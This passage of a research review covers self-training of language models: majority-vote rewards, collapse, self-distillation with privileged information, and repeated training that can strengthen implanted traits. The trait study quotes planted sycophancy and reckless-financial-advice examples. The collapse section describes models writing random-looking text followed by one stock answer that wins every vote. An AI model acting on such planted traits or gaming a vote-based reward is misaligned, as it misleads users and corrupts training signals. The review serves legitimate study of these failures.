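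At the first training step, Qwen3-4B-Base's vote was right on only 34% of the problems. But its errors had a coherence of at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The pushes from true labels had a coherence of 0.022 where the vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. On 76 problems in that batch, the vote was wrong although some attempts were right. The update from the whole batch still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them, by a first-order estimate. Nearly all of the helpful push came from the other problems, and it was as strong as it would have been with true labels.

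The contrast between random and rule-based errors mentioned at the start comes from the smallest of the five models. The rule marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so shorter attempts scored better on every problem. The table gives the estimated cosine similarity with the gold update.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
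| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the preference for short attempts outweighs the true labels, and the update points slightly away from the gold direction. The rule's errors had a coherence of 0.042 to 0.048, so the worked example used 0.045.

The damage depends on the size and direction of the errors as well as their coherence. Any part of the errors that lies along the gold update changes only the update's length. An off-the-shelf reward model, trained to score answers, had errors with a coherence of 0.054, yet its update had a cosine of 0.98 with the gold update.

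### From single updates to a training run

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once on votes and once on true labels. After 20 steps of training on votes, the errors were still incoherent, and misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24.

Training also corrected wrong majority votes on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's majority vote was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, the vote was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The vote went from right to wrong on only three of the other 68.

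It is less clear what the model learned from its wrong votes, but part of it was formatting. In the run with true labels, the share of attempts with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps, and a second voted run had reached 87% by step 10. Since unreadable answers are not counted in the vote, better formatting more easily explains why single attempts improved than why wrong majorities were corrected. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so some of the shared direction may have little to do with mathematics.

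Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On all of MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26 with true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training thus gave nearly all of the gain that true labels gave in single-attempt accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap in majority-vote accuracy at step 10, so misdirection within single updates probably does not cause it.

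Errors from successive updates may add up rather than cancel. Over nine checkpoints, the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated, but more slowly than the total gold update. All these results come from short training runs of a single model on mathematics problems.

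### Collapse

Longer runs often fail. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,000 hard problems, rewarding answers that won a vote among its 32 attempts at each problem. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as with true labels, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as agreement among the attempts jumped. The model had begun to write random-looking text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This answer won every vote and so earned the highest possible reward.

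He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward. Better settings delayed the decline but rarely prevented it, and even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Coherence describes the final state well because the same stock answer then earns a reward on every problem, so the errors all push the same way and no batch size averages them out. Coherence also fits the other rewards in the comparison. One rewarded the total probability of an answer, which favours short answers on every problem because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, and the model's answers became far too short. Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, since a model assigns very high probability to a phrase it has just written several times.

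But coherence explains the beginning of a collapse less well. The voting errors that Wilson and colleagues measured started out incoherent and accumulated more slowly than the signal. If that had continued, voting would have become safer over time, so something has to change before a collapse. Their measurements end at step 20, although the randomness of the model's output was already rising sharply after step 15.

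The collapse may happen because the model runs out of useful training signal. Once its attempts agree on the problems it can solve, those problems stop contributing to training. Most of the signal then comes from hard problems, where the vote is more often wrong. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse considerably by training only on the easiest third of their problems. They suggest a related reason, which is that a model can learn to agree with itself on hard problems more easily than it can learn to solve them.

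Small batches could also contribute, since Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 problems per update. At that size, even incoherent errors cause a misdirection of 0.48 in the worked example. But incoherent errors largely cancel across successive updates, so small batches alone should make training noisy rather than push it steadily in one direction.

Wilson et al. expect majority-vote training to fail when it repeats the same problems long enough for errors to accumulate. Contrary to this prediction, He et al. found that 600 updates on the same 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on sets of 512 or more did. On a small set, the model's answers to each problem probably soon agree, so all training weights drop to zero and learning stops. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ.

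The evidence is also mixed on whether the original model or the current one should vote on the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels throughout training. This prevented the collapse with little loss of accuracy, because fixed labels do not change when the model drifts towards a stock answer. Wilson and colleagues compared such labels with fresh votes at step 20. The original model's labels were nearly as accurate, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh votes, and slightly more misdirection. Fixed labels therefore seem to make training more stable but slow progress per update.

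### Wrong majorities that become entrenched

A wrong vote can also become entrenched on a single problem, as the sharpening theorem predicts, without the whole model collapsing. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) address this form of confirmation bias with an outside check, giving extra votes to attempts whose calculations prove correct when a program runs them.

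For a small mathematics model, the remedy raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 problems. The larger gain on AIME would be expected if errors cancel across 500 problems but not across 30. However, votes are also wrong more often on harder problems, which could also explain the difference, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

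In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point to votes with no clear winner. GRPO usually divides each weight by the standard deviation of the scores for that problem. If a share $f$ of the attempts match the vote, each of them then has the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each agreeing attempt gets an upward push of 2 when 20% of the attempts agree and 0.5 when 80% do. Four times as many attempts agree in the second case, so the total upward push is the same, and a vote with little agreement moves the model as much as one with strong agreement.

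Yan and colleagues therefore reinforce an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. On AIME 2025, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 26.9% with these rules and 16.8% with plain voting.

On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, plain voting raised the same model's accuracy from 10.1% to a peak of 14.5% before it fell. The stricter rules raised accuracy to 41.6%. A difference this large suggests that many of the wrong votes had something in common, but Yan and colleagues did not measure coherence. With a smaller model from the same family, plain voting did slightly better on Minerva than the stricter rules.

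### Training on raw samples

Self-distillation can work without a vote. Zhang and colleagues trained six models on their own unchecked programs, and all six improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points. The model with the largest gain improved most on hard problems, where its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose from 31% to 54%.

Training on ordinary samples would change nothing on average, because a model already fits its own output distribution perfectly. The gain must come from how Zhang and colleagues altered the sampling. They raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, and excluded all but the most likely tokens. Training then builds the altered probabilities into the model.

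Some positions in a program are "locks", where only one token is right, such as a particular variable name. Others are "forks", where several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature helps the model avoid errors at locks but makes it try the same approach every time at a fork. A high temperature lets it try different approaches at forks but makes errors at locks more likely.

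Suppose that at each lock the right token has a probability of 94% and the other 6% is spread evenly over 60 wrong tokens. The model then gets all 30 locks in a program right only 16% of the time. Sampling from only the three most likely tokens raises the right token's probability to 99.8% and the chance of getting all 30 locks right to 94%. At a fork where three good approaches have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, the same limit keeps all three. Once training has made errors at the locks unlikely, the model can sample at a higher temperature to explore the forks.

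In this example, cutting off unlikely tokens when the model is used would work just as well. In the actual experiment, adjusting the original model's temperature raised its score from 42.4% to at most 43.5%, while training raised it to 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single sampling setting can both sharpen the locks and even out the forks, whereas training can change each position differently.

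Correct solutions contribute surprisingly little to the improvement. In one test, the researchers doubled the sampling temperature and did not exclude unlikely tokens, which made the samples nearly gibberish. About 62% contained no code. Training on these samples still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as the researchers excluded unlikely tokens when running the trained model.

When the error is a misconception, the same cut reinforces it. A wrong token's probability rises from 94% to 99.8%, and the right token is usually removed. This method scores each token only by the probability the model already assigns it, whereas voting on final answers at least compares complete attempts.

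### Learning from the majority's solution

Besides supplying a reward, a majority vote can select a solution to guide training. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt each problem eight times and skip problems where fewer than half of the attempts agree. They put the longest of the agreeing solutions into the prompt of a copy of the model, the teacher. The student, which sees only the problem, trains on the attempts that disagreed with the majority, learning to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The method is on-policy because the student trains on text it has written itself.

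This method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five sets of competition problems from 41.0% to 49.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 43.6% to 54.3%, both without extended reasoning. With the vote as a plain reward and the same number of attempts, the two models reached 41.8% and 43.5%. The method also beat a version in which the teacher read the correct solution, which scored 46.3% and 52.0%. When the models reasoned at length before answering, they started at about 75% and gained only about two points.

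Most of the benefit comes from the reasoning in the majority's solution. When the teacher saw only the final answer, Qwen3-8B ended up below its score before training. In a sample of 64 problems, 13% of the majority answers were wrong, but requiring more agreement lowered the average score, from 58.6% at a 30% threshold to 57.1% at 50% and 44.4% at 90%. A strict threshold excludes more wrong answers, but it also excludes the problems on which the model's answers differ and there is something to correct.

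Li and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, and they report the best of several checkpoints without repeating the runs. They also did not test deliberately corrupted votes, so it is unknown whether wrong solutions cancel out here as wrong rewards do. A wrong solution in the teacher's prompt affects every token of the student's training text, and the same faulty reasoning in many solutions could well produce errors that add up.

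## When the teacher sees information the student lacks

In Li and colleagues' method, the teacher's prompt contained a solution that the model had written and selected by its own vote. Much of the 2026 work on self-distillation gives the teacher more reliable information, such as a worked solution from a dataset, an expert's demonstration or the error message from a failed program. The teacher and student are still the same model and differ only in their prompts. Researchers call the extra text privileged information because, as Song and Zheng explain, the student will not normally have it when deployed.

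### Scoring an attempt token by token

The student first writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ without help. The teacher, whose prompt also contains the extra text $c$, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that attempt. Training minimises

$$\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to position $t$, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Training directly updates only the student's weights. The teacher's either stay fixed or slowly follow the student's.

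This objective gives the student a correction at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives one number for a whole attempt. The corrections also apply to the student's own attempts, including the tokens that follow its mistakes. A model that has only imitated perfect solutions gets no practice at continuing after a mistake. Song and Zheng note that, in the worst case, a small error rate $\epsilon$ then leads to a total error that grows like $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

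The no-information argument no longer applies, because the training targets also depend on information from outside the model. The model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia can learn the correction if an encyclopedia entry in the teacher's prompt leads the teacher to favour "Canberra".

How strongly the student learns it depends on $D$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln(P_i/Q_i)$, which changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. Suppose the student gives "Canberra" 0.1% and "Sydney" 99.9%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If $P$ is the teacher, the upward push on the student's raw score for "Canberra" is the teacher's probability minus the student's, 0.899. If $P$ is the student, the push is only 0.009, because it includes the student's 0.1% probability as a factor.

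Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, conclude from this second case that a teacher can strengthen continuations the student already partly favours, but can hardly introduce new ones in a single step. This limit applies to confident misconceptions, because the student gives the right token almost no probability. OPSD, a widely studied method by Siyan Zhao and colleagues, puts the teacher first but caps each token's contribution, which limits the largest corrections.

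### Gains on familiar problems

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a successful attempt by the student or the errors from running its program. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their method, SDPO, reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts, and it worked better in larger models. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead use expert demonstrations, aiming to teach a model new skills without the loss of old ones that ordinary fine-tuning often causes.

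Adding feedback to the teacher's prompt does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on another set of programming tasks. The model scored 26.3% when the teacher's prompt included the results of running the code and 30.4% when it contained only the task, though scores varied widely between runs.

The LiveCodeBench result also has a weakness, since the same 131 problems were used for both training and testing, with some of the test cases held back. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems in half and trained three models on one half. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

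| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO thus corrected the models' programs for the problems they trained on, and the corrected programs passed unseen tests, but the gains did not carry over to other problems. A similar pattern appeared in science questions. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO, but lowered its average score in the other domains by 16.6 points. GRPO raised that average by 1.6 points.

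### Fewer expressions of doubt

A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely expresses doubt, and the student also learns this habit. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution affects expressed doubt in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". Without the solution, the model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer, and its answers averaged 13,000 tokens. With the full solution in the prompt, it used 8.8 in under 1,900 tokens. Shorter answers explain only part of the fall, since the rate per thousand tokens also dropped from 14 to about 5.

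They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers it had written without help changed its AIME 2024 score little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers it had written when given the solution lowered that score from 54.8% to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Every training answer was correct, so filtering for correct answers could not have prevented this drop.

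The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expressing doubt. An experiment by the same group in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer. Two models solved problems without seeing any solutions, but were told to express no doubt. Each model was then fine-tuned on 800 of its own correct answers. On AIME 2024, one model's score fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other's from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the drops are only two and four problems.

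Token-by-token training did similar damage. Kim and colleagues used SDPO to train the reasoning model on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. The model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The score fell less when the teacher's prompt included only the final write-up of each solution, without the exploratory reasoning.

To test whether expressing doubt mattered, they ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that losing these expressions causes some of the harm. The effect may be smaller because the word list misses other ways of expressing doubt, or because SDPO also causes harm in other ways.

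The loss also compounds over many rounds. If the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, a more confident student soon makes the teacher more confident too. In the experiments, even a slow update of this kind shortened answers and lowered accuracy more than a fixed teacher did.

Kim and colleagues suggest that chemistry improved and mathematics did not because of how varied the problems were. A model can solve practised types of problem without reconsidering its reasoning, but it needs to do so on new types. The chemistry training and test questions come from the same six types. When the researchers limited the mathematics training to 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly learned those too, with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512 problems it began to fall behind GRPO, and its score on the unfamiliar AIME problems suffered at every size.

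### Correcting an answer and removing a habit

The risk is greatest for "thinking models", which developers train to reason at length before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models with full solutions in the teacher's prompt and tested them on three sets of competition problems. The average scores of all five fell. Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative decline of 17%, while a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model lost less than one percentage point.

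A comparison using a larger teacher suggests that giving the teacher the solution makes the student worse. Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without solutions, but fell below its starting score, to 35.0%, when the same teacher had the correct solutions in its prompt.

The harm was greatest when the models were allowed to write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but at 32,000 tokens and above, the advantage shrank or reversed. The harm also depended on how the model wrote its training attempts. Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy if it wrote them with thinking mode off, even though the test had it on. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) likewise reports that the same teacher with the same set of solutions produced gains or losses depending on how the student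 answered during training.

Kaur and colleagues also scored the same attempts with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student had. In another that reached a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution lowered the probability of "But wait" at a point where the reasoning needed rechecking. These are selected examples, and the researchers say they have not shown that expressing less doubt caused the lower scores.

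A teacher that has the solution may discourage a student from questioning a wrong step because it can apparently use the solution to reach the right answer without identifying the mistake. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested separately whether models can recover from a mistake and whether they can detect one. When they cut off attempts just after a mistake and had the teacher finish them, Qwen3-8B reached a valid solution 63.0% of the time on its own and 88.5% with the solution in its prompt. But when asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, models of three sizes flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the wrong ones, even with the solution.

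Suppose that at a certain kind of step the student is wrong 40% of the time, cannot tell when, and writes "wait" 30% of the time. A perfect teacher would write "wait" after every wrong step and no right one. Since the student cannot tell these cases apart, it could at best learn the average rate of 40%, so it would check more often than before. Now suppose the teacher writes "wait" after only 20% of wrong steps and 2% of right ones. The average is then $0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.02$, or about 9%. A student that learned this rate would make as many mistakes as before but question fewer than a third as many of them.

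So the same training can correct a particular answer and weaken the model's habit of correcting its other answers. Confidence doesn't make the teacher less accurate, because it has the solution, but the student must work without the solution.

Training directly on corrections does not obviously solve the problem. In a small trial, Qiu and Agarwal fine-tuned students on verified repairs of wrong attempts. The students became better at predicting repairs to problems they had not trained on, but when they had to continue from a mistake themselves, they recovered less often than students trained with ordinary OPSD. The trial had only 20 to 25 test problems per model, and the original models already solved about nine in ten of them, leaving little room for improvement.

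### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A student can also lose correct answers that differ from the ones its teacher saw. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study teachers whose prompt contains one correct attempt, usually the student's own. They compare the ideal results of two kinds of training, each with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. Reinforcement learning with a reward $R$ leads to

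$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers are both correct, they have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. Self-distillation from a correct attempt $y^c$ leads instead to

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^c}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid y^c)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

The reward is replaced by a measure of how much the probability the model assigns to an answer increases after it reads a demonstration, averaged over demonstrations. The feedback therefore depends on the model's own biases and favours whatever the model associates with the demonstrations it is shown.

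Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by algebra three times as often as by drawing, and both methods always give the right answer. Its demonstrations come from its correct attempts, so three quarters of them use algebra. If each demonstration doubles the teacher's odds of using the same method, and $\beta=0$, one round of training raises the ratio of algebra to drawing to $3\times2^{0.75-0.25}$, or about 4.2. If the new model supplies the next teacher and demonstrations, the ratio rises to 6.5 after the second round and 10.8 after the third. By then drawing, though always correct, has fallen from 25% of solutions to 8%.

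In experiments on science questions, self-distilled models did better than GRPO models when given one attempt, but worse when given 16 attempts and only one had to be right.

| Model | Training | Single attempt | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

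Nicolicioiu and colleagues also built a path-finding task with several valid routes, some shorter than others. Self-distilled models did well on ordinary test cases but failed on a version with some routes removed, which a model could solve only if it had kept practising the harder routes. Varied demonstrations from other models did not help, so the lack of variety among the student's own attempts is not the whole cause. The teacher's preferences probably matter too. The analysis does not cover teachers that see error messages, which may have a different effect because the messages depend on the particular attempt.

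### What the solution contributes

All this assumes that the student learns something from the solution, even if only its style. Several experiments cast doubt on that assumption by changing what the teacher sees. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, replaced the correct solution with the solution to a different problem, or removed it, and Adhinarta and colleagues did the same. The table gives average competition mathematics scores for Qwen3-8B students that answered with thinking mode off. Absolute scores are not comparable between the two studies because Shrestha and Tessier's average includes the easier MATH-500.

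| Study | Teacher's thinking mode | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier | off | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier | on | 35.6% | 59.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | off | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | on | 19.3% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% |

The correct solution does not give the best result in any row. However, the studies disagree about teachers with thinking mode off, which produced large gains in one study and none in the other. It is hard to tell why, because the studies used different training problems and numbers of steps, and Shrestha and Tessier also penalised repetition when they tested these students. They trained each version only once. In their smaller models, the correct solution did help a teacher with thinking mode on in several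 mathematics tests.

If the gains don't come from the solution, they may come from behaviour the model already had. A Qwen3 model is far better at mathematics with thinking mode on than off, so a thinking teacher could teach a student a lot without seeing the solution. Adhinarta and colleagues found direct signs of this kind of transfer. After training, students of thinking teachers wrote answers about three to six times longer than before, and up to 70% of those answers contained a stray marker that normally closes a block of thinking, although thinking mode was off.

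Shrestha and Tessier tried to separate the two contributions. If $T$ and $N$ are the teacher's probabilities with and without the solution, and $S$ the student's, then

$$\ln T-\ln S=(\ln T-\ln N)+(\ln N-\ln S).$$

The first bracket is the effect of seeing the solution, and the second is what the teacher could contribute without seeing it. With a thinking teacher, the change in the student's predictions resembled the second more closely. But directions calculated from unrelated problems resembled that change about as closely, so the measurement does not prove that recovered behaviour caused the gains.

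Adhinarta and colleagues also compared training updates with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. In the Qwen3 models, the updates from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed somewhat away from that direction, with cosines between −0.21 and −0.07. The updates barely varied between runs, so averaging more of them would not correct this. Their errors are coherent, unlike those that Wilson and colleagues measured in majority votes. Some of these versions still raised accuracy considerably, so the direction of the first update is a poor predictor of the result of a whole run.

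Qiu and Agarwal provide the clearest evidence that showing the teacher a solution can help the student. Their teacher and student both used thinking mode, so without the solution the two would be identical and the student would have nothing to learn. Any change must therefore come from the solution. After 100 steps, ordinary OPSD left the three Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores. Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on having the solution, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores.

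## Quirks of values and belief under repeated training

Traits such as flattery can't be marked right or wrong against an answer key, so researchers can only measure how strongly a model shows a trait and whether its successor shows it more or less. Roe and colleagues did this for chains of models that began with an implanted trait. They call the usual result "idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated, like rounding a number to the nearest ten. Most of the implanted traits persisted or faded, but several other studies have found biases that grow from round to round.

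### Seven implanted traits

The seven traits range from eccentric to harmful. "Bliss" is a mystical, effusive tone, and "lucky" is superstitious optimism. The others are hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and "misalignment", which the researchers implanted with examples of reckless financial advice. In one sycophancy example, a user has replaced all their books with rocks and the model calls it a genius move.

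Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of such examples, which produced the seeded model. The seeded model then wrote new text, the next model trained on that text, and so on. The researchers used three kinds of training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers to everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
- In document training, it imitates free-form documents that continue a neutral opening phrase.
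- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

To score a model, they asked it twelve questions per trait, such as how to stay awake or when to start a new project. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. A run counted as strengthening if, in round four or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above that of the seeded model:

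$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge 15.$$

The researchers chose a 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in the judge's ratings, but the rule misses slow changes. A trait that rose by two points a round would need eight rounds to qualify, and one that started above 85 could never qualify.

The twelve questions also measure some traits only loosely. Those for NVIDIA pessimism never mention NVIDIA. They are about topics like road trips and houseplants, and the judge scores the answers for general caution. The researchers chose this approach because they thought a view about one company was too narrow to survive many rounds of training.

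### Imitation from a fresh start

The main imitation experiments started fresh in every round. With enough generated text, traits passed from round to round almost unchanged. The bliss score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed roughly level when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 rounds.

Small data sets gave erratic results. The lucky trait strengthened when Roe and colleagues seeded the model with 24 examples and drew 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to nothing by round six. In document training, bliss and misalignment strengthened in a 32-billion-parameter model with 30 documents per round, but held steady or faded with 50. Traits strengthened in 12 of 270 document-training runs.

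Sampling luck probably explains much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 typically differs from that figure by about nine percentage points, while in a sample of 1,000 it differs by less than two. The next model copies whatever the sample contains. These chance differences should weaken a trait as often as they strengthen it.

The researchers then reran the cases that had strengthened, using the same settings but different random seeds. None strengthened again in one set of ten reruns for the lucky trait, while five of ten did in one set for sycophancy. The table gives the totals for all the reruns of supervised fine-tuning. The first column of results covers reruns that kept the original seeded model, and the second covers reruns that also trained a new one.

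| Trait | Same seeded model | New seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, fresh start | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The second column understates how reliably the trait strengthens. Two extra seed examples could take a model from barely hopeless to strongly hopeless. With 14 examples the score passed 5, with 16 it passed 40, and with 18 it passed 80. Because of this sensitivity, a new model seeded with 16 examples often didn't acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to strengthen. The first column matches the situation of a developer whose model already has a bad habit.

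In that column, hopelessness strengthened in 36 of 60 reruns, although the original models scored below 5 for it, so the increase does not look like chance. One possible reason is the size of the data sets. In one of these settings, the seeded model learned from 16 examples and its successor from 40 answers. The trait strengthens so steeply with training that the extra data could easily push the successor to the high end. Whatever the cause, plain imitation repeatedly strengthened a trait in at least one case.

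### Preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train a model on people's judgements. Each training example contains a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question. Training minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

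In every pair, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, without using a judge to compare them. They meant this to represent users who always like the newest version best. Each round started from the previous round's weights, which also served as the reference.

Under these conditions, the lucky trait strengthened in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, and in some runs it became extreme. Bliss also rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. When each round restarted from the original model instead, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. They rose only with a constant learning rate and a large data set, and stopped rising after the second round.

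A simplified calculation shows why the restart matters so much. Treat every answer as either showing the trait or not, and let $L_t$ be the log odds of the trait after round $t$, with $L_0$ for the original model. If training ran until the loss reached its minimum, the new log odds would be those of the reference model plus $\frac{1}{\beta}(L_t-L_0)$. Short training gets only part of the way, so replace $1/\beta$ with a smaller number $\eta$. With continued training the reference is the latest model, and

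$$L_{t+1}-L_0=(1+\eta)(L_t-L_0).$$

With a fresh start the reference is the original model, and

$$L_{t+1}-L_0=\eta\,(L_t-L_0).$$

Imitation from a fresh start also multiplies the gap by a factor that is 1 for a perfect copy and less than 1 if training stops early. In the table's hypothetical example, the original model shows a trait in 5% of answers and the seeded model in 10%, imitation copies 80% of the gap, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

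| Round | Imitation, fresh start | Preferences, fresh start | Preferences, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 5.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 94% |

Imitation stops changing the student once it matches its target, but a comparison with the original model sets only a direction, so training can keep moving the model. The further the model has moved from the original, the more their answers differ, and the harder the next round pushes it the same way. These errors are coherent in the sense that Wilson and colleagues used for majority votes, because every pair of answers pushes the weights towards the trait.

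In another version of the experiment, Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of the original model, and the lucky trait still strengthened. They expect this whenever the older model shows the trait less than the newer one. With this setup, each step in the simplified calculation is $\eta$ times the previous one, so the trait would rise and level off if $\eta$ is below 1.

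Roe and colleagues conclude that strengthening most likely comes from continual training after the initial model is built, and they suggest limiting how many preference rounds build on one another. But when they trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it, they found no significant strengthening. Hopelessness also strengthened no more often with continued training than with a fresh start. Given these controls, keeping the weights seems dangerous mainly when the training also pushes the model away from its past behavior.

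The result also depends on the assumption that users always prefer the newest answers. Real users may well like a little more warmth or agreement each time, but few would keep choosing answers that had become absurd. The researchers acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme.

### Loss of coherence as a brake

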